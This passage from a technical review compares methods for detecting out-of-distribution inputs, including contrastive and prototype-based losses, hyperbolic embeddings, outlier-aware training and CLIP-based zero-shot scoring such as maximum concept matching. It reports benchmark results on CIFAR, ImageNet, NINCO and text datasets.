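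Tack and colleagues tested CSI by training on a single class and treating all the others as unseen. Compared with the best earlier method, CSI raised the average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.943 on CIFAR-10, from 0.798 to 0.896 on the broad categories of CIFAR-100, and from 0.857 to 0.916 on 30 ImageNet classes. When they retrained the best earlier method on CIFAR-10 with CSI's ResNet-18 architecture, it scored 0.898, so the architecture doesn't explain the gain. The averaging at test time may explain some of the gain.

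These tests don't evaluate SupCon either, because a single known class provides no different labels to contrast. Tack and colleagues do use the SupCon loss for labelled data, treating each combination of class and rotation as a separate class. With four rotations, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 become 40.

SSD (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) pairs label-free contrastive features with the Mahalanobis distance to one cluster that contains all the known pictures. Its labelled version, SSD+, uses SupCon. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR95 of 67.2% for SSD+ with CIFAR-100 as the known classes, against 83.6% for softmax confidence on a standard network. But using the energy score on a standard network lowered the average to 70.7%, so a better score for the ordinary classifier gives more than three quarters of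 the apparent gain.

### Three losses under the same conditions

Keshtmand and colleagues changed little except the loss. They trained ResNet-50 encoders with cross-entropy, a label-free contrastive loss (MoCo) and SupCon, each for 300 epochs with batches of 256 images and the same augmentations. All three encoders produced 128 features scaled to unit length, so the scaling can't explain any difference between them, as it might when SupCon is compared with an ordinary classifier. They then applied two scores to each encoder: a Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance matrix for each class, and a kernel density estimate that ignores the labels. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over eight runs.

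| Known classes | Unseen classes | Score | Cross-entropy | Label-free | SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 0.875 | 0.784 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Kernel density | 0.883 | 0.576 | 0.882 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.891 | 0.908 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Kernel density | 0.950 | 0.574 | 0.962 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 0.731 | 0.614 | 0.746 |
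| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 0.726 | 0.569 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Mahalanobis | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.818 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Kernel density | 0.853 | 0.567 | 0.828 |

Keshtmand and colleagues tested 16 pairs of datasets, including several sets of small greyscale pictures. Whether SupCon did better than cross-entropy depended on the score used for detection. With the Mahalanobis distance, SupCon had a higher AUROC on 14 of the 16 pairs. With kernel density, it had a higher AUROC on only five and tied on one.

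A fairer comparison uses the score that works best for each encoder. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, SupCon's best result is 0.902 and cross-entropy's is 0.883, a gain of 1.9 percentage points. With the roles of the two datasets reversed, the gain is 1.5 points. For CIFAR-100 against house numbers, cross-entropy is ahead by 3.0 points. These differences show that the choice of loss has a modest effect, although picking the better score requires pictures of the unseen classes, which a detector in use wouldn't have.

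Training for 300 epochs with batches of 256 may still suit one of the three losses better than another, since a contrastive loss depends on the other pictures in the batch.

### Why the result depends on the score

Keshtmand and colleagues found that contrastive features vary strongly in several directions, which can help or harm detection depending on the score used. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for the spread in each direction, but kernel density uses one bandwidth for all directions. A bandwidth wide enough for the directions with a large spread blurs differences in the others.

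The Mahalanobis score also uses the class labels, since it fits one Gaussian per class. This matters most for the label-free encoder. Switching from kernel density to Mahalanobis raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.576 to 0.784, compared with a rise of 0.020 for SupCon and a small drop for cross-entropy.

Label-free training did well mainly on far-OOD pictures. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and the Mahalanobis score, it had the highest AUROC of the three on handwritten digits (0.988) and beat cross-entropy on house numbers, but it was by far the worst on CIFAR-100. A label-free encoder keeps enough information about colour, texture and layout to distinguish a digit from a photograph of an animal or vehicle. But a new kind of animal may differ from the known ones only in details that matter for telling classes apart, and label-free training gives those details no special weight.

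Label-free training wasn't reliable on far-OOD pictures, however. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it scored 0.895 on pictures of clothing but only 0.398 on handwritten digits, worse than chance. The greater variety of known pictures may have made the digits less distinctive, though SupCon (0.625) and cross-entropy (0.656) also did poorly on them.

Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022), in *Is it all a cluster game?*, compared the same three kinds of training with more scores and different numbers of clusters, and found no clear winner. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the novel ones, they reproduced the strong result of label-free training with the Mahalanobis distance to a single cluster. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, cross-entropy training with the cosine similarity to the class means did best. Label-free training does better with a single cluster because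 its classes overlap too much for separate clusters to help.

SupCon separated the known classes of CIFAR-10 more clearly than cross-entropy, and earlier in training, but it was not consistently better at detecting novel concepts. A single threshold for all classes usually did slightly better than a separate threshold for each, even though the widest class was almost 2.5 times as wide as the narrowest. The ranking of the training methods also depended on the architecture. On a ResNet-18, label-free training beat both methods that use labels, whereas on the larger ResNet-50 the order depended on the datasets and the score.

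### Shaping the space around prototypes

Later methods change the loss itself to suit a distance-based detector. CIDER, which Ming, Sun and colleagues published in 2023, gives each class one prototype μ_c of unit length and trains the encoder with two terms:

L_compact = −(1/N) Σ_i ln [ exp(z_i · μ_y(i) / τ) / Σ_c exp(z_i · μ_c / τ) ]

L_disperse = (1/K) Σ_c ln [ (1/(K − 1)) Σ_(j≠c) exp(μ_c · μ_j / τ) ]

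Here y(i) is the class of picture i. The first term pulls each picture towards its own class's prototype. It has the same form as the NormFace loss, except that the prototypes are running averages of the features instead of learned weights. The second term pushes the prototypes apart.

The dispersion loss is meant to leave wide gaps between the classes where unseen inputs can fall. If the prototypes of trucks and airplanes are 60 degrees apart on a circle and the cat prototype is 150 degrees from each, the loss at τ = 0.1 is about 0. Spacing all three 120 degrees apart lowers it to −5. SupCon's theoretical optimum already spaces the classes evenly, so the extra term can help only because real training does not reach that optimum.

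One prototype per class is a crude description if a class is varied. PALM, from Lu and colleagues (2024), gives each class six. It computes the probability of class y as

P(y | z) = Σ_k w_yk exp(p_yk · z / τ) / Σ_c Σ_k w_ck exp(p_ck · z / τ)

where p_ck is prototype k of class c, and the weights w_ck measure how strongly the picture belongs to each prototype. The main loss is −ln P for the correct class. With one prototype per class, it reduces to CIDER's compactness term. A second loss arranges the prototypes themselves:

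L_proto = −(1/M) Σ ln (A / B)

The sum runs over all M prototypes. For each prototype, A is the sum of its exponentiated similarities to the other prototypes of its class, and B is the same sum over all other prototypes, whatever their class. Minimising this loss pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

The next table is from a comparison by Peng, Yu and colleagues, which uses a ResNet-34 and takes CIFAR-100 as the known classes. The far-OOD figures are averages over house numbers, textures and three sets of scenes. The entry kNN+ combines SupCon features with the nearest-neighbour score, and PID is their own method.

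| Method | FPR95, far-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 83.6% | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| Energy | 70.7% | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| SSD+ | 67.2% | 0.859 | 0.737 |
| kNN+ | 60.2% | 0.861 | 0.759 |
| CIDER | 47.0% | 0.872 | 0.733 |
| PALM | 33.4% | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| PID | 25.3% | 0.939 | 0.677 |

The far-OOD results improve steadily down the table. Against CIFAR-10, however, softmax confidence on an ordinary classifier has the highest AUROC and PID the lowest. This test comes closest to isolating a change of class, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same larger collection of photographs. The methods that most shape the space around the known classes are much better at rejecting pictures that look different, but on this pair they are worse at rejecting new objects in similar pictures.

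Peng, Yu and colleagues do report better near-OOD detection on average, with an AUROC of 0.800 for PID against 0.723 for softmax confidence. That average includes resized ImageNet pictures, on which PID scored 0.960. Zhang and colleagues left similar resized sets out of OpenOOD because of their obvious artifacts, and Tack and colleagues had released corrected versions. On the corrected ImageNet pictures, PID lost its advantage over PALM, scoring 0.804 to PALM's 0.805.

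The table also can't show how much of the gain comes from the loss, because it doesn't include the natural comparison for kNN+, an ordinary classifier scored by nearest-neighbour distance alone.

### Letting the number of prototypes vary

A class such as apples may need fewer prototypes than one with more varied pictures. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that PALM's use of six prototypes for every class can cause problems. On CIFAR-100, 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes had almost the same position, including some for leopards and tigers and some for roses and tulips.

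Their method, APEX, chooses a number for each class before training. It extracts features with DINOv2, a large vision model, groups each class's pictures into k clusters, and selects the k that minimises

m(k) ln n_c − 2 ln L_c(k)

where m(k) is the number of parameters the clusters need, n_c the number of pictures in the class, and L_c(k) how well the clusters fit. More clusters always fit at least as well, but each one adds to the penalty. Training then proceeds much as in PALM.

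On the same five far-OOD sets, adapting the number of prototypes to each class lowered the average FPR95 from PALM's 33.4% to 30.1%, and prototypes of different classes no longer coincided. A control that gave each class the number chosen for another class still lowered the average FPR95 to 30.8%. Most of the gain thus came from letting the numbers differ between classes, not from matching them to particular classes, and the remaining 0.7 points are within the variation between runs (±1.3).

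APEX also divides each class's Mahalanobis distance by a factor that grows with the quality of its prototypes (how tightly they fit their own class and how far they are from others). This lowered the FPR95 to 29.3%, again a change smaller than the variation between runs. The same score lowered a CIDER network's FPR95 from 47.0% to 43.4% without any change to the training. On 100 ImageNet classes, where all the networks started from pretrained ResNet-50s, the differences between methods were much smaller. The average FPR95 was 37.9% for kNN+, 37.5% for CIDER, 33.9% for PALM and 32.4% for APEX.

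PID, short for "prototype birth and death", adjusts the number of prototypes during training. If the pictures assigned to a prototype are more than twice as spread out as the class average, PID splits the prototype in two. Later, it removes prototypes that are too close to another class relative to their distance from the nearest prototype of their own class. On CIFAR-100, the total number of prototypes rose to 726 and then fell to 168, far below PALM's 600.

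PID lowered the FPR95 by 8.1 points compared with PALM, but more than half of this came from one set of scenes, iSUN, where the rate fell from 41.6% to 18.5%. The result also depends on splitting a prototype at 2.0 times the average spread, which gives 25.3%. Splitting at 1.9 gives 36.7% and at 2.1 gives 38.6%, both worse than PALM. Without pictures of unseen classes, a user would have no obvious way to find the right value. The chosen setting may also have done well partly by chance, since nearby values did much worse.

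### Prototypes in hyperbolic space

Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, keep one fixed prototype per class but change the geometry. They place the features inside a ball of radius 1, where the distance between two points is

d(x, y) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖x − y‖² / ((1 − ‖x‖²)(1 − ‖y‖²)) )

Distances grow rapidly towards the edge. A point halfway from the centre to the edge is at a distance of 1.10 from the centre, a point 90% of the way is at 2.94, and one 99% of the way is at 5.29. This leaves room for many classes near the edge, so the space suits a tree, with general categories near the centre and specific classes further out.

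They first arrange the prototypes so that the distances between them match the distances between classes in a hierarchy, such as CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories. An additional loss keeps classes at the same level of the hierarchy equally far from the centre. Then they train the encoder with cross-entropy, using the negative distance to each prototype as its logit. A picture whose features lie at the centre is equally far from every class, so the classes get equal probabilities. They hope that unseen pictures will land there or between the known classes.

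The baseline for the hyperbolic network was a standard ResNet-34 classifier trained in the same way, and each of 13 scores was applied to both. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the hyperbolic network had the higher average AUROC for 11 of the 13 scores. The average rose from 0.771 to 0.824 for softmax confidence and from 0.833 to 0.855 for nearest neighbours. Because the encoder, training procedure and score were the same, this is stronger evidence for the method than most comparisons between published detectors. However, the hyperbolic network received the class hierarchy as extra information.

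The near-OOD results changed much less. The AUROC rose for eight scores and fell for five, and the standard classifier had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.791.

Kasarla and colleagues also compared their method with CIDER and PALM, using the nearest-neighbour score and 128-dimensional prototypes for all three.

| Method | Average AUROC | AUROC, near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 0.862 | 0.754 |
| PALM | 0.878 | 0.790 |
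| Hyperbolic prototypes | 0.895 | 0.785 |

The CIDER and PALM networks were pretrained public models, so their training may have differed in length and augmentation. The average gain over PALM is 1.7 points, but PALM is still slightly better on near-OOD classes. The two 2026 papers average over different test sets, so we can't tell from these results whether hyperbolic prototypes are better than APEX or PID.

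### Adding outliers to the contrastive loss

Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues (2023), in *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning*, add examples of what to reject. Their starting point is SupCon with a prototype θ_c for each class in place of the usual linear classifier. The loss −f · θ_y pulls the encoder's features f towards the prototype of the correct class. For outliers, they add two terms:

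L_pictures = (1/N_o) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ)

L_prototypes = (1/N_o) Σ_i (1/K) ln Σ_k exp(f_i · θ_k / τ)

In both, i runs over the N_o outliers. The first pushes outliers away from the known pictures z_j, and the second away from the class prototypes. Neither pulls outliers together, since they may have nothing in common.

If no outliers are available, the method makes artificial ones by mixing the features of a known picture with those of the most similar picture from another class:

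f_outlier = λ f_i + (1 − λ) f_j

Seifi and colleagues give the example of a motorcyclist, whose features may lie between those of pedestrians and vehicles. The table shows the FPR95 with CIFAR-10 as the known classes.

| Training | Average over ten test sets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.0% | 40.7% |
| SupCon with prototypes | 14.5% | 41.0% |
| The same, with artificial outliers | 13.5% | 36.0% |
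| The same, with real outliers | 12.0% | 36.4% |

Most of the average gain came from SupCon with prototypes, before any outliers were added, and about two thirds of that gain came from two sets, handwritten digits and iNaturalist. On CIFAR-100, SupCon with prototypes barely changed the FPR95, but adding outliers helped, and artificial outliers worked as well as real ones. This suggests that near-OOD detection benefits from pushing features out of the space between similar classes, which SupCon does not do on its own.

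Real outliers also helped the ordinary cross-entropy classifier. Fine-tuning it to give outliers a higher energy than known pictures, and so a lower detection score, reduced its average FPR95 from 23.0% to 16.6%. This narrowed the lead of the contrastive method with real outliers from 11 points to 4.6.

### Text classifiers

Researchers can fine-tune a language model with a contrastive loss without altering the inputs, so experiments on text can test the loss without augmentation as a possible explanation. In *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four classification datasets: two of film reviews, one of newsgroup posts and one of questions. They used cross-entropy alone or added one of two contrastive losses, and tested each version with four detection scores.

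One of the added losses was SupCon. The other continues to push classes apart after SupCon's gradient has almost vanished. It averages the squared distances between texts of the same class and adds a penalty for pairs from different classes:

max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_n‖²)

Here h is a text's feature vector before any scaling to unit length. The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class in the batch, so the penalty is zero only when texts from different classes are at least that far apart. The table gives the average FPR95 when the unseen texts came from other tasks.

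| Score | Cross-entropy | With SupCon | With the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 35.0% | 46.3% | 33.7% |
| Energy | 34.7% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| Cosine to the nearest known text | 9.7% | 13.0% | 3.8% |

SupCon made detection worse with all four scores. The margin loss improved it with all four, but switching from softmax confidence to Mahalanobis made a much larger difference than either loss. The margin loss did about as well when Zhou and colleagues replaced its distance with one based on cosines, so unit length alone doesn't explain the difference between the two losses. Accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

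These unseen texts were easy to recognise, since a film review has little in common with a sentence from a translation dataset. Zhou and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they held out one class of a dataset as the unseen class. With the Mahalanobis score, the margin loss raised the AUROC in this test only from 0.755 to 0.766 for questions and from 0.772 to 0.785 for newsgroup posts. For questions, the FPR95 worsened from 56.1% to 61.3%.

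New topics within familiar kinds of text are still hard to detect, as Balachandran's 2026 results on posts about Macintosh hardware showed. Those experiments did not use contrastive training, so they don't show whether a margin loss would have helped.

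## Detecting novel concepts with image-text models

Image-text contrastive training uses captions instead of class labels, and a detector built on it needs only the names of the known classes. The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures and released in 2021. A user can turn CLIP into a classifier for cats, trucks and airplanes by supplying those three words. CLIP scores how similar a picture is to each word, and the user can use the same scores to reject pictures of anything else. Researchers call this zero-shot detection because the model gets no training on the task.

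### Two encoders trained to match

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn a picture and a piece of text into vectors of the same size. Training takes a batch of N pictures with their captions, scales all the vectors to length one, and computes the cosine similarity of every picture with every caption. Write v_i for picture i and t_i for its caption. The loss has two halves:

L_image = −(1/N) Σ_i ln [ exp(v_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_i · t_j / τ) ]

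L_text = −(1/N) Σ_i ln [ exp(v_i · t_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_j · t_i / τ) ]

L = (L_image + L_text) / 2

The first half is low when each picture is closer to its own caption than to the other captions. The second is low when each caption is closer to its own picture than to the other pictures. The loss is called symmetric because it treats the two directions alike. Suppose a batch contains two pairs with these cosines:

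| | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red truck" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cat | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Picture of the truck | 0.20 | 0.28 |

At a temperature of τ = 0.07, the softmax along the rows gives the correct captions probabilities of 0.90 and 0.76. The softmax down the columns gives the correct pictures probabilities of 0.81 and 0.86. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these four probabilities, about 0.19. Training also adjusts the temperature, which started at 0.07 and ended at about 0.01 in the released models.

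Each picture's only positive is its own caption, so the loss pushes two cat pictures away from each other's captions, much as label-free contrastive training pushes the pictures' features apart. But the captions mention far more things than any fixed list of classes. Unlike a network trained only on cats, trucks and airplanes, CLIP can reduce its loss by learning how a dog differs from a cat whenever a batch contains captioned pictures of both.

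### Class names as prototypes

To build a classifier, the user puts each class name into a sentence such as "this is a photo of a cat" and passes it through the text encoder. The resulting vector t_k is the prototype for class k. A new picture with features v gets the label whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to v, s_k = cos(v, t_k). The text vectors act as a classifier based on cosine similarity (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*), replacing the weight vectors that a network with an ordinary final layer would have to learn from labelled pictures.

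Ming and colleagues used the 1,000 ImageNet class names as prototypes and measured an accuracy of 67.0% for CLIP-B, a version with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, and 73.3% for the larger CLIP-L. Training a linear layer on labelled ImageNet pictures raised these figures to 79.4% and 84.1%. Class names are therefore less accurate than learned weights, but switching to a new task requires only a new list of names.

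### Maximum concept matching

This classifier still has to choose from its list, so a detector must judge whether even the best match is good enough. Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), which is softmax confidence computed from the cosines:

S_MCM = max_k exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

They set τ to 1. A simpler score would be the highest cosine itself, but CLIP's cosines between pictures and class names mostly lie between 0.1 and 0.3, and some pictures match every name fairly well. Suppose there are 100 known classes and two pictures with these cosines:

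| Picture | Highest cosine | Each of the other 99 | MCM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a known class | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.0110 |
| From an unseen class | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.0103 |

The unseen picture has the higher maximum cosine, so ranking by that value makes it appear more familiar than the known picture. MCM ranks the two correctly because the gap between the best match and the others is larger for the known picture. The MCM score is 1 / (1 + 99 exp(−0.10)) for the known picture and 1 / (1 + 99 exp(−0.03)) for the unseen one.

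Both are close to 0.01, which an even split among 100 classes would give. With cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, the score can't exceed 0.0122, so it is useful only for ranking pictures. At such a high temperature it is approximately

S_MCM ≈ (1/K) [ 1 + (s_max − s_mean) / τ ]

where s_max is the picture's highest cosine and s_mean its average over all K classes. MCM therefore ranks pictures by how far the best match exceeds the average one. The later LogitGap score measures nearly the same thing directly.

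A temperature of 1 is about 100 times CLIP's temperature at the end of training. As with ordinary classifiers, a low temperature would make the score depend mostly on the second-best match, so a picture of a husky that also resembles a malamute could rank below a picture of a novel concept. Ming and colleagues found similar performance for all temperatures from 0.5 to 100.

### A guarantee for the softmax

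Ming and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, MCM accepts no more unseen pictures than the highest cosine does. They assume that an unseen picture matches all the class names about equally, apart from the best one. Formally, let s_2 be the picture's second-highest cosine. There must be a number δ such that every unseen picture satisfies

(1/(K − 1)) Σ_i (s_2 − s_i) < δ

where the sum leaves out the best-matching class. Let λ be the threshold on the MCM score and λ_raw the threshold on the highest cosine. The theorem guarantees that MCM's false acceptance rate is no higher if τ exceeds

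T = λ (K − 1)(λ_raw + δ − s_2) / (Kλ − 1)

The proof works out how high an unseen picture's best cosine must be for MCM to accept it. Acceptance means that the sum of exp((s_i − s_max)/τ) over all classes is below 1/λ. Because eˣ is never less than 1 + x, the total lead of the best class over the others must then exceed (K − 1/λ)τ. The assumption limits how much of this lead can come from low cosines among the remaining classes, so the best cosine must exceed

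s_2 − δ + τ(K − 1/λ) / (K − 1)

If τ is above T, this value is above λ_raw, so every unseen picture that MCM accepts would also pass the threshold on the highest cosine.

To check the condition, Ming and colleagues treated 100 ImageNet classes as known and plant photographs from iNaturalist as unseen. They estimated λ_raw as 0.26, δ as 0.03, s_2 as 0.23 and λ as 0.011 from plots of the scores. These values give T = 0.65, below the temperature of 1 that they used. An unseen picture would need a cosine of about 0.29 to pass MCM, compared with 0.26 without the softmax.

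The check depends heavily on the rounding of λ. If λ is 0.0105, then T ≈ 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies at τ = 1. For it to apply with the other estimates unchanged, λ must be above about 0.01063. Raising the temperature hardly helps, because it moves λ closer to 1/K and also raises T. By the approximation above, the condition is that 95% of known pictures have a best cosine at least about 0.06 above their average.

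The calculation also uses one typical value of s_2, although s_2 varies from picture to picture. With s_2 = 0.19 and λ = 0.011, T would be 1.09. The guarantee is weakest for unseen classes that resemble known ones (near-OOD classes). For example, a wolf may match "husky" and "malamute" well and the other names poorly, which requires a much larger δ.

The experiments support the softmax better than the theorem does. With CLIP-B and all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the softmax lowered the average FPR95 from 69.1% to 42.7%. For a list of 20 varied ImageNet classes, the rate fell from 13.9% to 2.6%. But for a list of pet breeds, the highest cosine alone did better, at 0.1% against 1.7% with the softmax. A picture of a pet probably matches all the breed names fairly well, so the size of the cosines is more informative than how far the highest exceeds the others.

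### Results on ImageNet in 2022

The next table shows Ming and colleagues' main results with ImageNet-1K as the known classes, averaged over iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes. They trained the linear layer on CLIP's image features for labelled ImageNet pictures.

| Detector | FPR95, CLIP-B | FPR95, CLIP-L | AUROC, CLIP-B | AUROC, CLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, class names only | 42.7% | 38.2% | 0.908 | 0.915 |
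| Softmax confidence, trained linear layer | 59.9% | 53.7% | 0.820 | 0.857 |
| Energy, same linear layer | 35.9% | 29.4% | 0.923 | 0.935 |

At the time, it was remarkable that a model with no training on the task could compete with specialised methods. MCM with CLIP-L did slightly better than a method that fine-tuned a large ResNet and had an FPR95 of 40.0%. Detection got worse as the list of classes grew. With CLIP-B, the average FPR95 was 0.3% for ten ImageNet classes, 32.6% for a hundred and 42.7% for a thousand.

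Two later studies make these results look less impressive. Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, repeated the test with CLIP-B and got an FPR95 of 52.2% on iNaturalist, where Ming and colleagues had reported 30.9%. Their results for SUN scenes and Textures were close to the originals. They attributed the iNaturalist difference to different CLIP weights, but Ming and colleagues had reported similar results with OpenAI's weights, so the cause remains unclear.

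Results also depend on the test set, since Places and Textures contain many known objects. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf et al.) reports that on NINCO, a cleaner and more difficult test set, MCM was not competitive with classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1K.

### How much depends on the score

MCM differs from a detector built on an ordinary ImageNet classifier in that its prototypes come from text, its encoder was trained on a far broader collection of images, and it uses a different scoring function. Any of these differences could explain its good results. The evidence suggests that broad pretraining is the main cause, although a poorly chosen scoring function can cancel the benefit. Class names are mainly useful as a substitute for labelled images.

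The trained linear layer's results depend heavily on the score. With CLIP-L, replacing softmax confidence with energy lowered the FPR95 by 24 percentage points, although the encoder, layer and training pictures stayed the same. MCM's FPR95 was 15.5 points lower than that of softmax confidence and 8.8 points higher than that of energy. A detector can therefore get very good results from CLIP's features without text at test time, if labelled pictures are available.

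Part of MCM's lead over softmax confidence may come from its temperature, which flattens the probabilities far more than the one used to train CLIP. The linear layer used the ordinary softmax. Liang, Li and Srikant had already shown that high temperatures improve detection with ordinary classifiers, so a fairer comparison would also raise the temperature for the linear layer.

MCM's formula doesn't require text either. Bitterwolf and colleagues applied it to ordinary classifiers, using the average features of each class's pictures as prototypes. On NINCO, this outperformed softmax confidence fairly consistently across networks.

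Ming and colleagues' strongest evidence for using text is a comparison with the Mahalanobis distance. On ImageNet-1K, with the same CLIP-B image encoder, Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 0.731 and MCM had 0.908. But they compared MCM with only this one image score, which they computed on unnormalized features. Adaloglou and colleagues later found, on a larger CLIP model, that relative Mahalanobis beat the plain version by an average of 10.75 percentage points across four tests. Much of the gap between Mahalanobis and MCM may therefore be due to a weak image score.

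The Mahalanobis distance did best even in one of Ming and colleagues' own tests. The known classes were land birds and water birds, and the unseen pictures showed similar backgrounds without birds. The FPR95 was 2.2% for Mahalanobis, 5.9% for MCM and 39.6% for softmax confidence on a classifier fine-tuned on the bird pictures. That classifier had probably learned to use the backgrounds, since water birds usually appeared in front of water.

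### Pretraining without text

Broad pretraining can greatly improve detection even without text. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took networks pretrained on large image collections, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and tested how well they detected CIFAR-10 classes as novel. The best earlier AUROC on this near-OOD task was about 0.85.

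| Network | Pretraining labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (BiT) | Yes | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Larger ResNet (BiT) | Yes | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | Yes | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| ViT-B/16 (DINO) | No | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |

The networks pretrained with labels were all trained on ImageNet-21K. The transformer reached 0.955, and a version with a ResNet at its base reached 0.962. The two ResNets did worse despite the same pretraining data, so the architecture matters as well. The researchers scored about 0.96 when they tried the task themselves.

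DINO, a transformer pretrained without labels, still beat the earlier record. Its AUROC was 4.3 points below that of a network with similar accuracy trained with labels, and Fort and colleagues attribute the gap to the labels. However, Adaloglou and colleagues list DINO among the networks pretrained on the smaller ImageNet, so its narrower pretraining may account for part of the gap.

Fort and colleagues found a similar gain with DNA sequences. Their known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unseen classes were 60 groups discovered after 2016. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters in unlabelled sequences and then fine-tuned it on the known classes. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score rose to 0.775, from 0.648 with an earlier convolutional network. The change of architecture may have contributed to the gain.

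In the same study, CLIP did much worse on CIFAR-100 when it had only the names of the known classes. Its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 was 0.695. Adding the CIFAR-10 names to the list raised it to 0.947. The score in this case is the total probability of the known classes:

S = Σ_known p_k

Suppose a picture of a dog has cosines of 0.24 with "cat", 0.16 with "truck" and 0.15 with "airplane". At τ = 0.01, the softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.9995. If the list also includes "dog", with a cosine of 0.28, the three known classes together get only 0.018. Adding the names of unseen classes works very well, but the user has to know which new classes will appear. Fort and colleagues' pretrained transformer did even better, scoring 0.987, with one labelled picture of each unseen class.

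CLIP's low score without the extra names shows that text prototypes aren't enough by themselves. It doesn't show that captions are worse than labels for pretraining, because the transformers, unlike CLIP, were also trained on CIFAR-100 images.

### The same encoder with and without class names

Adaloglou and colleagues tested more directly what the names add. They kept one very large encoder fixed, a CLIP ViT-G trained on two billion captioned pictures, and changed only the information available to the detector. The table shows the AUROC, and each column heading lists the known classes first.

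| Score | Information about known classes | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ImageNet / NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to nearest training picture | Pictures | 0.876 | 0.982 | 0.840 |
| Softmax over names, as in MCM | Names | 0.942 | 0.973 | 0.834 |
| Energy, layer trained on name-based labels | Pictures and names | 0.950 | 0.985 | 0.887 |
| Mahalanobis | Labelled pictures | 0.731 | 0.911 | 0.815 |
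| Relative Mahalanobis | Labelled pictures | 0.963 | 0.988 | 0.893 |
| Energy, layer trained on true labels | Labelled pictures | 0.963 | 0.991 | 0.904 |

Scores based on names beat scores based on unlabelled pictures by 6.6 percentage points in the first test but were slightly worse in the other two. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which uses labelled pictures, beat the names in all three tests, but plain Mahalanobis distance, using the same labelled pictures, did not. Whether text or image features perform better can therefore depend on which image score the researchers choose.

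The third row of the table uses a method that Adaloglou and colleagues call pseudo-label probing. It labels each unlabelled training picture with the class name that has the highest cosine similarity to it, then trains a linear layer on those labels. On NINCO this raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.887, 1.7 points below the result with true labels. Class names thus carry most of the information that labels would provide, but comparing them directly with a new picture loses some of it.

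CLIP's encoder learned its image features from captions, so even the scores that use only images benefit indirectly from text. Adaloglou and colleagues also tested three encoders pretrained on ImageNet-21K without captions, adding only a trained linear layer and the energy score. These encoders reached AUROCs of 0.952 to 0.959 on NINCO, compared with 0.904 for CLIP ViT-G with the same kind of layer and score. ImageNet-21K has about 14 million images, less than 1% of the number CLIP ViT-G trained on.

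CLIP ViT-G did better than those encoders on CIFAR. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, it scored 0.963, while they scored between 0.892 and 0.930. Pretraining seems to help most when it resembles the task, and ImageNet-21K contains the known ImageNet classes along with many related ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues found little sign that overlap with NINCO's classes explained the benefit of pretraining. They also compared fine-tuned networks using relative Mahalanobis, and found that a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K was a better detector on NINCO than CLIP-pretrained ones.

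How researchers adapt the encoder also affects the results. Fine-tuning the three ImageNet-21K encoders on ImageNet-1K lowered their AUROC on NINCO to between 0.888 and 0.929. Adaloglou and colleagues similarly report that leaving CLIP's encoder fixed worked better than fine-tuning it, by an average of 7.3 points for CLIP ViT-H. But they used energy to score the fixed encoder and softmax confidence to score the fine-tuned one, so some of the gain probably comes from the different scoring methods.

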